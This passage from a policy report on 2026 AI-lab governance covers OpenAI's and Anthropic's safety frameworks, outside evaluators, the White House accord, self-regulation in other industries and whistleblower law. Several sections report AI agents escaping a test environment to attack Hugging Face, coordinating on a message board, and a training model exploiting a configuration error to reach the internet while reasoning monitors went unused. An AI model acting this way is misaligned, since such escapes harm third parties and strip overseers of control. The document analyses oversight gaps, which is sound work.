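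In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or crossing its thresholds. A change in the technology is a good reason for a company to change its rules, but OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model became Critical, and Astra reached that level before it did. Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have been following a standard it had already set.

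The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge the change and determine that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### What two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI cannot rewrite one set of its rules alone. These are the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, required before they agreed not to object when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The mission of such a corporation is normally hard to enforce in court. Garrison Lovely reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) that legal scholars could not find a case in which a Delaware public benefit corporation had been held liable for failing to pursue its mission.

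On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If launching a model in October instead of December would earn $500 million (an invented figure), directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that gain for shareholders against the danger, but OpenAI's directors could not. The rule is easier to get round than it looks, because a director who favoured the launch could argue that the money would pay for research and so serve the mission.

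Under the agreements, the board committee can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would permit it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least once a quarter, and either attorney general can go to court.

Not For Private Gain considered this a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, but its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) identified several weaknesses. The mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. An unpublished OpenAI document apparently defines the committee's powers in more detail. And the nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt its directors to favour speed.

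The group's September 2026 review was more critical. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help oversee the business, even though the committee's members serve part time. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI had until late October to add a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's arrival that September would meet this requirement, provided he did not also join the other board. Two other recent appointees had joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

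The review also covered how the committee handled the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on those tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. Blumenthal also asked Altman whether the company had ever rejected the committee's advice.

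The reviewers were hardly neutral, and they worked from public information. The committee may have had staff, and may have intervened without announcing it. But OpenAI could easily have shown that, and the first annual report on its mission required by the agreements was nearly due. Outside reviewers could only ask for the company's records, but a court can demand them. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

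### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before its main rivals had anything similar. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models needed tighter security and stronger protection against misuse. Under the policy, if models' capabilities grew faster than Anthropic could build the safeguards, it would stop training stronger models until the safeguards caught up.

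| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models |
| October 2024 | Use interim protections and, if those were inadequate, restrict or stop; possibly lower its requirements if a rival had already crossed the same threshold without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Make no general promise to stop alone; consider a delay if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant |

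Anthropic made smaller revisions in between. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed one of its security standards so that its defenses no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The change may have reflected a realistic view of what the company could achieve, but the timing made it look as if the launch date had influenced the rule.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the larger change to Time in February 2026, saying he did not think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors went ahead. Company policy now includes the same argument for staying in the race. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

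If Anthropic would never have kept its original promise, withdrawing it was more honest, and a detailed risk report gives critics something to examine. But a promise to stop is valuable mainly when stopping is difficult. Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition was making it harder to keep, seven months before its chief executive wrote that the industry had to slow down. Employees who had joined because of the 2023 policy could reasonably feel that the company had changed the terms.

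Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any security incident, according to TechCrunch, as cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson mentioned the same delay to Axios without giving its length. Six weeks is a real setback in a race this close, and Anthropic's policy no longer contained a general promise that would have required the delay.

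Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 to elect a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees can influence who runs Anthropic, but they do not approve individual models, which OpenAI's committee can do. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's leaders were to control the company through a "Founder LLC" after its share sale. How much influence the trustees keep will depend on how their powers fit with those of the LLC.

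### What evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators could tell the public whether a company follows these rules, but only if the company gives them enough access and lets them publish. Anthropic went further than OpenAI on both. It announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

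OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, partly to meet its commitments under that year's White House accord. The terms vary considerably, as Mowshowitz explained in detail.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
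| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | One run; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its report. These protections are useful, but OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, which readers would then have to take on trust.

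Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz noticed a larger omission, that nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Dario Amodei had proposed in September that this be the main job of embedded evaluators, and Altman had promised to match Anthropic. An evaluator with that job could have learned which two tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed and whether its replacement passed them. Transluce may get closer to that role in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan a longer assessment that would include how test results affect release decisions.

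Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve who was on the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The lack of standards is a fair point, and each additional person with access to an unreleased model adds a security risk. A short pilot is a sensible way to begin, as long as OpenAI does not treat it as fulfilling Altman's promise.

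Besides more access, evaluators need enough people and time to read what a company gives them. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Models that may never go on sale

In November 2026 Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of her sources thought researchers would find a way to control such models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. One compromise under discussion was to keep the best models inside the company and sell only what they helped produce, for example in science or mathematics.

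Keeping a model in-house protects the public from customers who would misuse it. It protects much less against loss of control, since an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It also leaves the company as the only user of a very powerful system. Several employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with the seriousness of the risks, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety.

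An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The reply did not address the worry about models the company never releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed that worry, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models.

The written rules are weakest on internal use of models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The Preparedness Framework covers internal use, but OpenAI can change it without breaking a law. The agreements with the attorneys general let the board committee oversee development and demand precautions, but the strongest power they specify is to halt a release.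 Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from customers but did not in itself prevent OpenAI's staff from using it.

OpenAI has tightened its internal controls since the summer. It now tries to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. The company has also built a system that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures apply long before a release, and some are expensive,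 but OpenAI adopted them by choice and could drop them if it decides they cost too much.

One remedy is to inspect models on a schedule. Suppose a company trains a model in January, uses it all year for its own research and releases a weaker version in December. An inspection before release would come eleven months late and might cover only the weaker model, while quarterly inspections would have covered the stronger one several times. METR tried something like this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and METR intends the exercise to be repeated periodically whether or not a release is due. But companies joined voluntarily, and each decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

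## The White House accord of 2026 and the record of voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives. He and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term he wants federal agencies to use for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

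The text fills about a page. The signatories wrote that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problem.
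3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, they added that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

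The design is sensible, since each layer checks the ones below it. But OpenAI already had something like all four layers when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July: monitors, staff to run them, outside testers and a board committee on safety. A company can have every layer and still miss an attack, so the accord's effectiveness depends heavily on details it leaves out.

### What the accord leaves open

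One missing detail is who may act as the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define a qualified assessor, independence, or a conflict of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells audits of this kind and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but she gives a fair example of the problem, which is that a firm could help a company design its safety controls and then return to certify them. Anthropic's billion-dollar contract with Accenture may or may not be compatible with independence, and the accord provides no way to decide.

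Business Standard noted that the accord also does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company will therefore agree on the scope of its audit with a firm it pays. An auditor could examine only the safeguards against biological misuse and truthfully report that they work, without ever looking at the kind of test from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

The findings go to a committee of directors, who have no duty to publish them. The original text also had no deadlines or penalties. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could define safety on their own terms and faced no consequences for a breach, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) likewise argues that the companies remain free to set the scope and scale of their own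 oversight. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the industry, noticed that the text does not mention pacing, though Amodei had called for it 17 days earlier.

Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, credits the accord with embedding outside experts who can blow the whistle if something goes wrong. But the text calls only for "independent assessments", which an auditor could carry out in a short visit without meeting any worried employees. None of the four layers gives staff a way to report a danger, although staff noticed the early signs of the Hugging Face breach before any board committee is known to have heard of them.

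### What "morally binding" can mean

When reporters asked whether the accord was binding, Trump replied that it was "morally binding", a phrase that attracted some mockery. People do keep promises that no court would enforce, out of conscience or because others will think less of them if they don't. Conscience constrains a company less than a person, since the executive who made the promise may leave and the directors may feel no shame about breaking a pledge they never signed. Whether a company keeps such a promise therefore depends mostly on its concern for its reputation.

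Breaking a promise can hurt a company's reputation only if people can see the breach. Anyone can check whether a company published a report by the date it promised, but a company that promised "robust" controls can always maintain that its controls are robust. Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government's committee on foreign investment, where the law required terms to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he applied that standard to the accord and found that it failed. The accord says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove them false.

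Martin is a little too harsh about the wording. The accord ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", which is a promise in any ordinary sense. But the companies described the promise so loosely that one of them could do very little and still claim to have kept it.

A voluntary promise can also gain some legal force once a company makes it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has long brought cases against firms that broke their own privacy policies, arguing that they had deceived their customers. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the commission has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. It might therefore act against a company that advertised an audit it never had, but probably not against one that commissioned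 a weak audit and described it accurately.

The FTC confirmed a broad investigation of several AI companies in the same week as the accord. Lina Khan, who chaired the commission under President Biden, advised people to take the news with "a huge grain of salt", because her successor, Andrew Ferguson, had said that Trump alone decides what the agency does (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that works with the signatories on the accord. A company that breaks its promises will have less to fear if the head of the agency that could sue it is also helping to show that the accord works, though Ferguson may well be able to do both jobs honestly.

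### The dates set in December

On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on some deadlines, which the White House then published. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part for Musk's side. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider tell if a company broke it? |
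|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly, since a company could give existing staff a new name |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes the standards |
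| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a compliance review by an independent committee of directors | No, because a company that misses the date can still have aimed for it |

These dates are an improvement, because journalists can ask on 1 January who each company's auditor is. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December can hardly have tested much by the end of January, so the first board reviews will probably depend on what management tells the directors. Each company also sets its own standards, described as "minimum internal standards" in the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so the six companies could each adopt a different minimum.

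Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further in their autumn agreements with evaluators, which suggests that they were responding to competition for a good reputation and pressure from staff as well as to the accord.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

All six companies had made promises like these before. In July 2023 President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. Nine more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and were to last until laws on much the same subjects took effect.

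Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the administration knew even then that voluntary pledges would not be enough. Biden therefore followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked it on returning to office, removing the federal regulation that the companies' promises were meant to lead to.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risk was intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20, including all six signatories of the White House accord.

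The 2026 accord is therefore weaker than what the same companies had promised two years earlier. It contains no thresholds and no promise to stop. It does add the auditor and the board committee, which could in principle have checked whether the companies were keeping the Seoul promises, but the signatories did not link them to those promises. In February 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause, which is hard to reconcile with what it agreed in Seoul, and it suffered no penalty beyond criticism.

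### How well companies kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 pledge. They listed in detail what a company would do to keep each of the eight commitments, and searched for public evidence of each action. The average company scored just over half the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

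A zero in the study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good security but not describe it publicly because the details could help thieves. That is a plausible reason to withhold some details, but the company could still let an outsider confirm that the protection exists without publishing how it works. The score is also limited by what the 2023 commitments covered. The eight commitments were mostly about theft, misuse and disclosure, and did not include containment during testing, so OpenAI could rank first even though its agents would escape from a test environment the following summer.

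In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published under the Seoul commitments. They scored each one against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already present across the twelve would have scored 52%, so the low scores were not simply due to criteria that no company could meet.

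Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, though both were important parts of what they had promised in Seoul. They also had no systematic way to look for dangers nobody had yet thought of. The study graded documents, so it cannot show how carefully the companies behaved, and a low mark on a demanding scale does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promise. But if a framework doesn't specify when a company would stop, nobody can check whether the company has kept its promise to do so.

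Some companies failed to meet even the easier commitments. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published a framework. xAI released a draft at the February 2025 deadline, but it applied only to future models. The company said it would produce a revised version within three months and took about six. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available some weeks before publishing its safety information, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it had honoured them. The dispute went no further because the signatories had appointed nobody to decide such questions.

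### Chemicals: a programme without sanctions

Khan told ABC News that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure", citing social media as an example. Evidence from older industries is more precise, and some of it is more encouraging.

In December 1984, a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry feared that the public and Congress would hold all of its members responsible, and in 1989 it adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Its trade association required every member to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and communication with neighbours. Companies reported their own progress. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association was not known to have expelled any member for ignoring the codes.

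Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000). They could compare members with non-members because American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions. They followed more than 3,000 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with those of others of its size and type. Members were improving more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector had also been more likely to join.

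King and Lenox explained this as a problem of opportunism. A company with a bad record gains most from the programme's good name, and if nobody checks, it can benefit without paying for improvements. Membership then becomes a poor sign that a company is careful. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later took more account of differences between firms that joined and firms that did not, and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants.

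"Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents" (2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by 69%, still without sanctions or outside verification. One likely reason this result differs so much from the one for emissions is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from extra emissions falls on the neighbours. A voluntary programme can teach a company to do what is already in its interest, but it is much less effective when the benefits go mainly to others.

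An AI agent breaking into another company's computers is more like the emissions than the explosion. Hugging Face, the victim, had to find the intruder and clean up. OpenAI later faced delays, lawsuits and lost trust, but it would have suffered very little if the incident had stayed secret.

### Nuclear power: inspection with a regulator behind it

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened American nuclear utilities as Bhopal would later frighten chemical companies. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every company that runs an American nuclear power plant has joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know from their own work where plant staff might hide problems. The team rates the plant, and chief executives learn in front of their peers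 how they compare.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the law requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

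In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, according to INPO's chief executive, the typical number was zero. The number of these shutdowns is a reasonable sign of how smoothly a plant runs. But nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC, the federal regulator, was tightening its own rules over the same years.

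Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had changed little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric's directors a scathing assessment of its managers, and the company's top executives soon left.

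INPO and the NRC together still make mistakes. Both missed a hole in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers discovered in 2002. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, down to a thin inner lining.

INPO's ratings are confidential, like the auditors' findings under the White House accord. INPO's defenders think confidentiality makes plant staff speak more freely, and they may be right. But the NRC can read INPO's evaluations and has its own inspectors at every plant. Keeping findings from the public is easier to accept when someone with the power to act on them can see them.

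### Aviation: when the company certifies itself

The regulator overseeing Boeing's 737 MAX had ample legal power, but 346 people died in two crashes of the aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019. The plane's MCAS software relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf, so at Boeing, people paid by the company represent the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and that by November 2016 Boeing was handling 79 of 91.

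Some Boeing employees saw problems before the crashes. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake, a delay that he found would be catastrophic in flight. A House transportation committee report of September 2020 found that several of the employees who represented the FAA knew of this result, and found no evidence that anyone had passed it on to the agency. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged the head of the programme to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. The head of the programme could have acted on the warning, but production continued. Investigators have not shown that such mistakes caused either crash.

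The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Their legal role was to put safety before the schedule. An AI company's internal safety team, the second layer of the accord, would share an employer and deadlines with the people it checks, but would have no public authority to report to.

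The FAA's experience also shows that a regulator in reserve is of little use if it gets its information only from the company. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft but did not know it had reason to. In 2020, after the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf and set penalties for managers who interfered with them.

### Which of the conditions the accord meets

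The record of the three industries suggests that self-policing works when one company's failure hurts the others, outsiders inspect the companies, a bad result has consequences for the company, and a public authority can step in. INPO met all four conditions, while Responsible Care partly met the first and did poorly on pollution.

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | Boeing and the 737 MAX | White House accord |
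|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Partly, through the industry's reputation | Yes, through reputation and shared liability | Weakly, since a rival could gain | Partly |
| People from outside the company inspect it | No | Yes, including staff of other utilities | Only in part; Boeing's employees did much of the work | Promised, on terms each company sets |
| A poor result costs the company something | No | Yes, through premiums and pressure from peers | Mostly after the crashes | No |
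| A regulator can step in | Yes on emissions, but it did not enforce the programme | Yes, and it can close a plant | Yes, but it lacked vital information | Not under the accord |

Shared fate is the hardest of these to judge for AI. If a system escaped control and killed everyone, no company would survive, and a lesser disaster could lead to strict rules for all of them. But most failures will be smaller, and those can help a rival. A business that no longer trusts OpenAI with its data may buy from Anthropic instead. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so one could tell another about an embarrassing near miss without losing customers. The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. It saw that oil companies' rivalry and fear of revealing secrets would make INPO harder to copy, but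 still recommended a similar body to supplement government oversight. AI companies compete more fiercely than oil companies and have more valuable secrets.

The companies have agreed only to meet and discuss standards, and each will police itself, although Sanger reported that Trump told reporters they were "really going to be policing each other". Mutual inspection would bring the accord much closer to INPO. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks examining OpenAI's test environments would know where to look for problems and would have no reason to go easy on a competitor. But inspection by rivals would also raise trade-secret and antitrust problems. Martin thinks Trump's signature could signal that federal officials will tolerate cooperation on safety, but Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together (Law360's *FTC Chair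 Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

The missing sanction matters most when safety is expensive. Martin's point about incentives is that a company will move money and computing power from capabilities to safety only if a failure would cost it more than slowing down. Suppose a month's delay to fix a monitor would cost a company $300 million in sales. If it skips the fix, nothing in the accord costs it a dollar. An insurer that raised its premiums by $400 million, or a regulator that could stop the release, would change the decision even for an executive who cared only about profit. (The figures are invented.)

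### The defenders' case

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, argued that the companies were accepting responsibility and imposing new controls on themselves, which was "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". He has a point about speed. The companies signed 17 days after Amodei's essay. The European Union took more than three years to turn its first draft of the AI Act into law, and the 2021 draft had almost nothing about general-purpose models, so legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared.

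Rules written for one kind of system can also become outdated. Biden's 2023 order singled out models by the amount of computation used to train them. About a year later, companies began to get large gains by letting models reason for longer when answering, and a training threshold does not count that computation. A standard that six companies can revise at their next meeting would adapt more quickly. Their engineers also know far more about the models than most officials do. The small federal institute that Biden created to test the models has, in Sanger's words, been "a bit player" in the current debates.

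Some evidence suggests that voluntary practice can prepare the way for law. A few companies chose to write safety frameworks in 2023, the Seoul signatories promised to do the same, and California then made frameworks compulsory for large developers. Legislators could see which ideas worked before requiring them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", and Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. On that view, critics are wrong to judge a first draft as if it were a finished system of control.

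These are good reasons to let companies write technical standards and do much of the inspecting, but weaker reasons to leave out an authority that can act on the results. INPO had expertise and could change its standards quickly, without waiting for Congress, while the NRC kept the power to close a plant. The companies' own proposals leave room for such an arrangement. At a G7 meeting in the summer of 2026, company leaders suggested that governments share some oversight duties with them through a common standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and someone could enforce them.

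The companies could move the accord in that direction without a new law. They could publish each auditor's name, contract and main findings, which Desai recommends in part, and allow any employee to speak to the auditor in private. They could agree to send every serious finding to a government body and the board at the same time. None of this would take longer than hiring the auditor. It would still depend on the companies' consent, and a company that received a bad audit three weeks before a launch would have a strong reason to withdraw that consent.

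## Laws that protect AI staff who warn

The White House accord gives AI companies' staff no way to report a danger, and a company can rewrite its reporting policy at any time. An employee who takes a warning to the government therefore depends on the law to keep her job. American law has protected whistleblowers for decades, but mostly when they report that someone has broken a rule.

The United States has no general whistleblower statute. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal laws for private-sector workers each cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states other than New York protect only reports of illegal conduct. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. If a federal engineer and an OpenAI researcher wrote the same memo about the same model, only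 the engineer would clearly have that protection.

The signatories of the 2024 right-to-warn letter complained of this gap. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that the government should hear about serious risks to national security and public safety even when they come from lawful AI development.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature closed part of this gap with SB 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. The rules do not mention contractors, and they protect an employee only if she is responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model causing a catastrophe, or deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A researcher who builds monitors would qualify, but an engineer who trains the largest models might not, even though he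 may see the danger first. Jacob Coxon might have qualified only in his last week at Anthropic, after he moved to safety research.

An employee who qualifies can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The risk must meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, so a foreseeable accident that would kill 20 people would not count. She can also report that the company has violated SB 53, for instance by ignoring its published safety framework, and for this she does not have to predict any casualties. In both cases she needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so she is still protected if she makes an honest mistake.

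SB 53 protects an employee only if she reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague who is also covered by the law and has the authority to deal with the report. The law would not protect what she told an outside evaluator such as METR. Disclosures to METR were part of the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send an employee who files one monthly updates on the investigation, and show the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses. This is stricter than OpenAI's written policy, which lets the compliance team decide whether to tell the board. But a quarter is a long time in this industry. A report filed on 1 July 2026, a week before OpenAI's agents began using their message board in earnest,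 could lawfully have reached the directors at the end of September.

If the company punishes an employee for her report, she can sue. She has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had said nothing. This would be hard for an employer that refuses to explain a dismissal.

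A court can also order the company to keep her in her job while the case continues. In deciding, the court must consider how the punishment might frighten her colleagues, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. SB 53 lets the court award legal fees but does not specify back pay or damages, so she would have to seek those under other laws.

Employees outside the safety teams have less protection. An older California statute lets any of them report a violation of law, including SB 53. An accountant who learns that the company has skipped a test its framework requires can therefore tell the Attorney General. If the framework never required the test, she has no clear protection, no matter how dangerous it was to skip it.

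### The proposals in Congress

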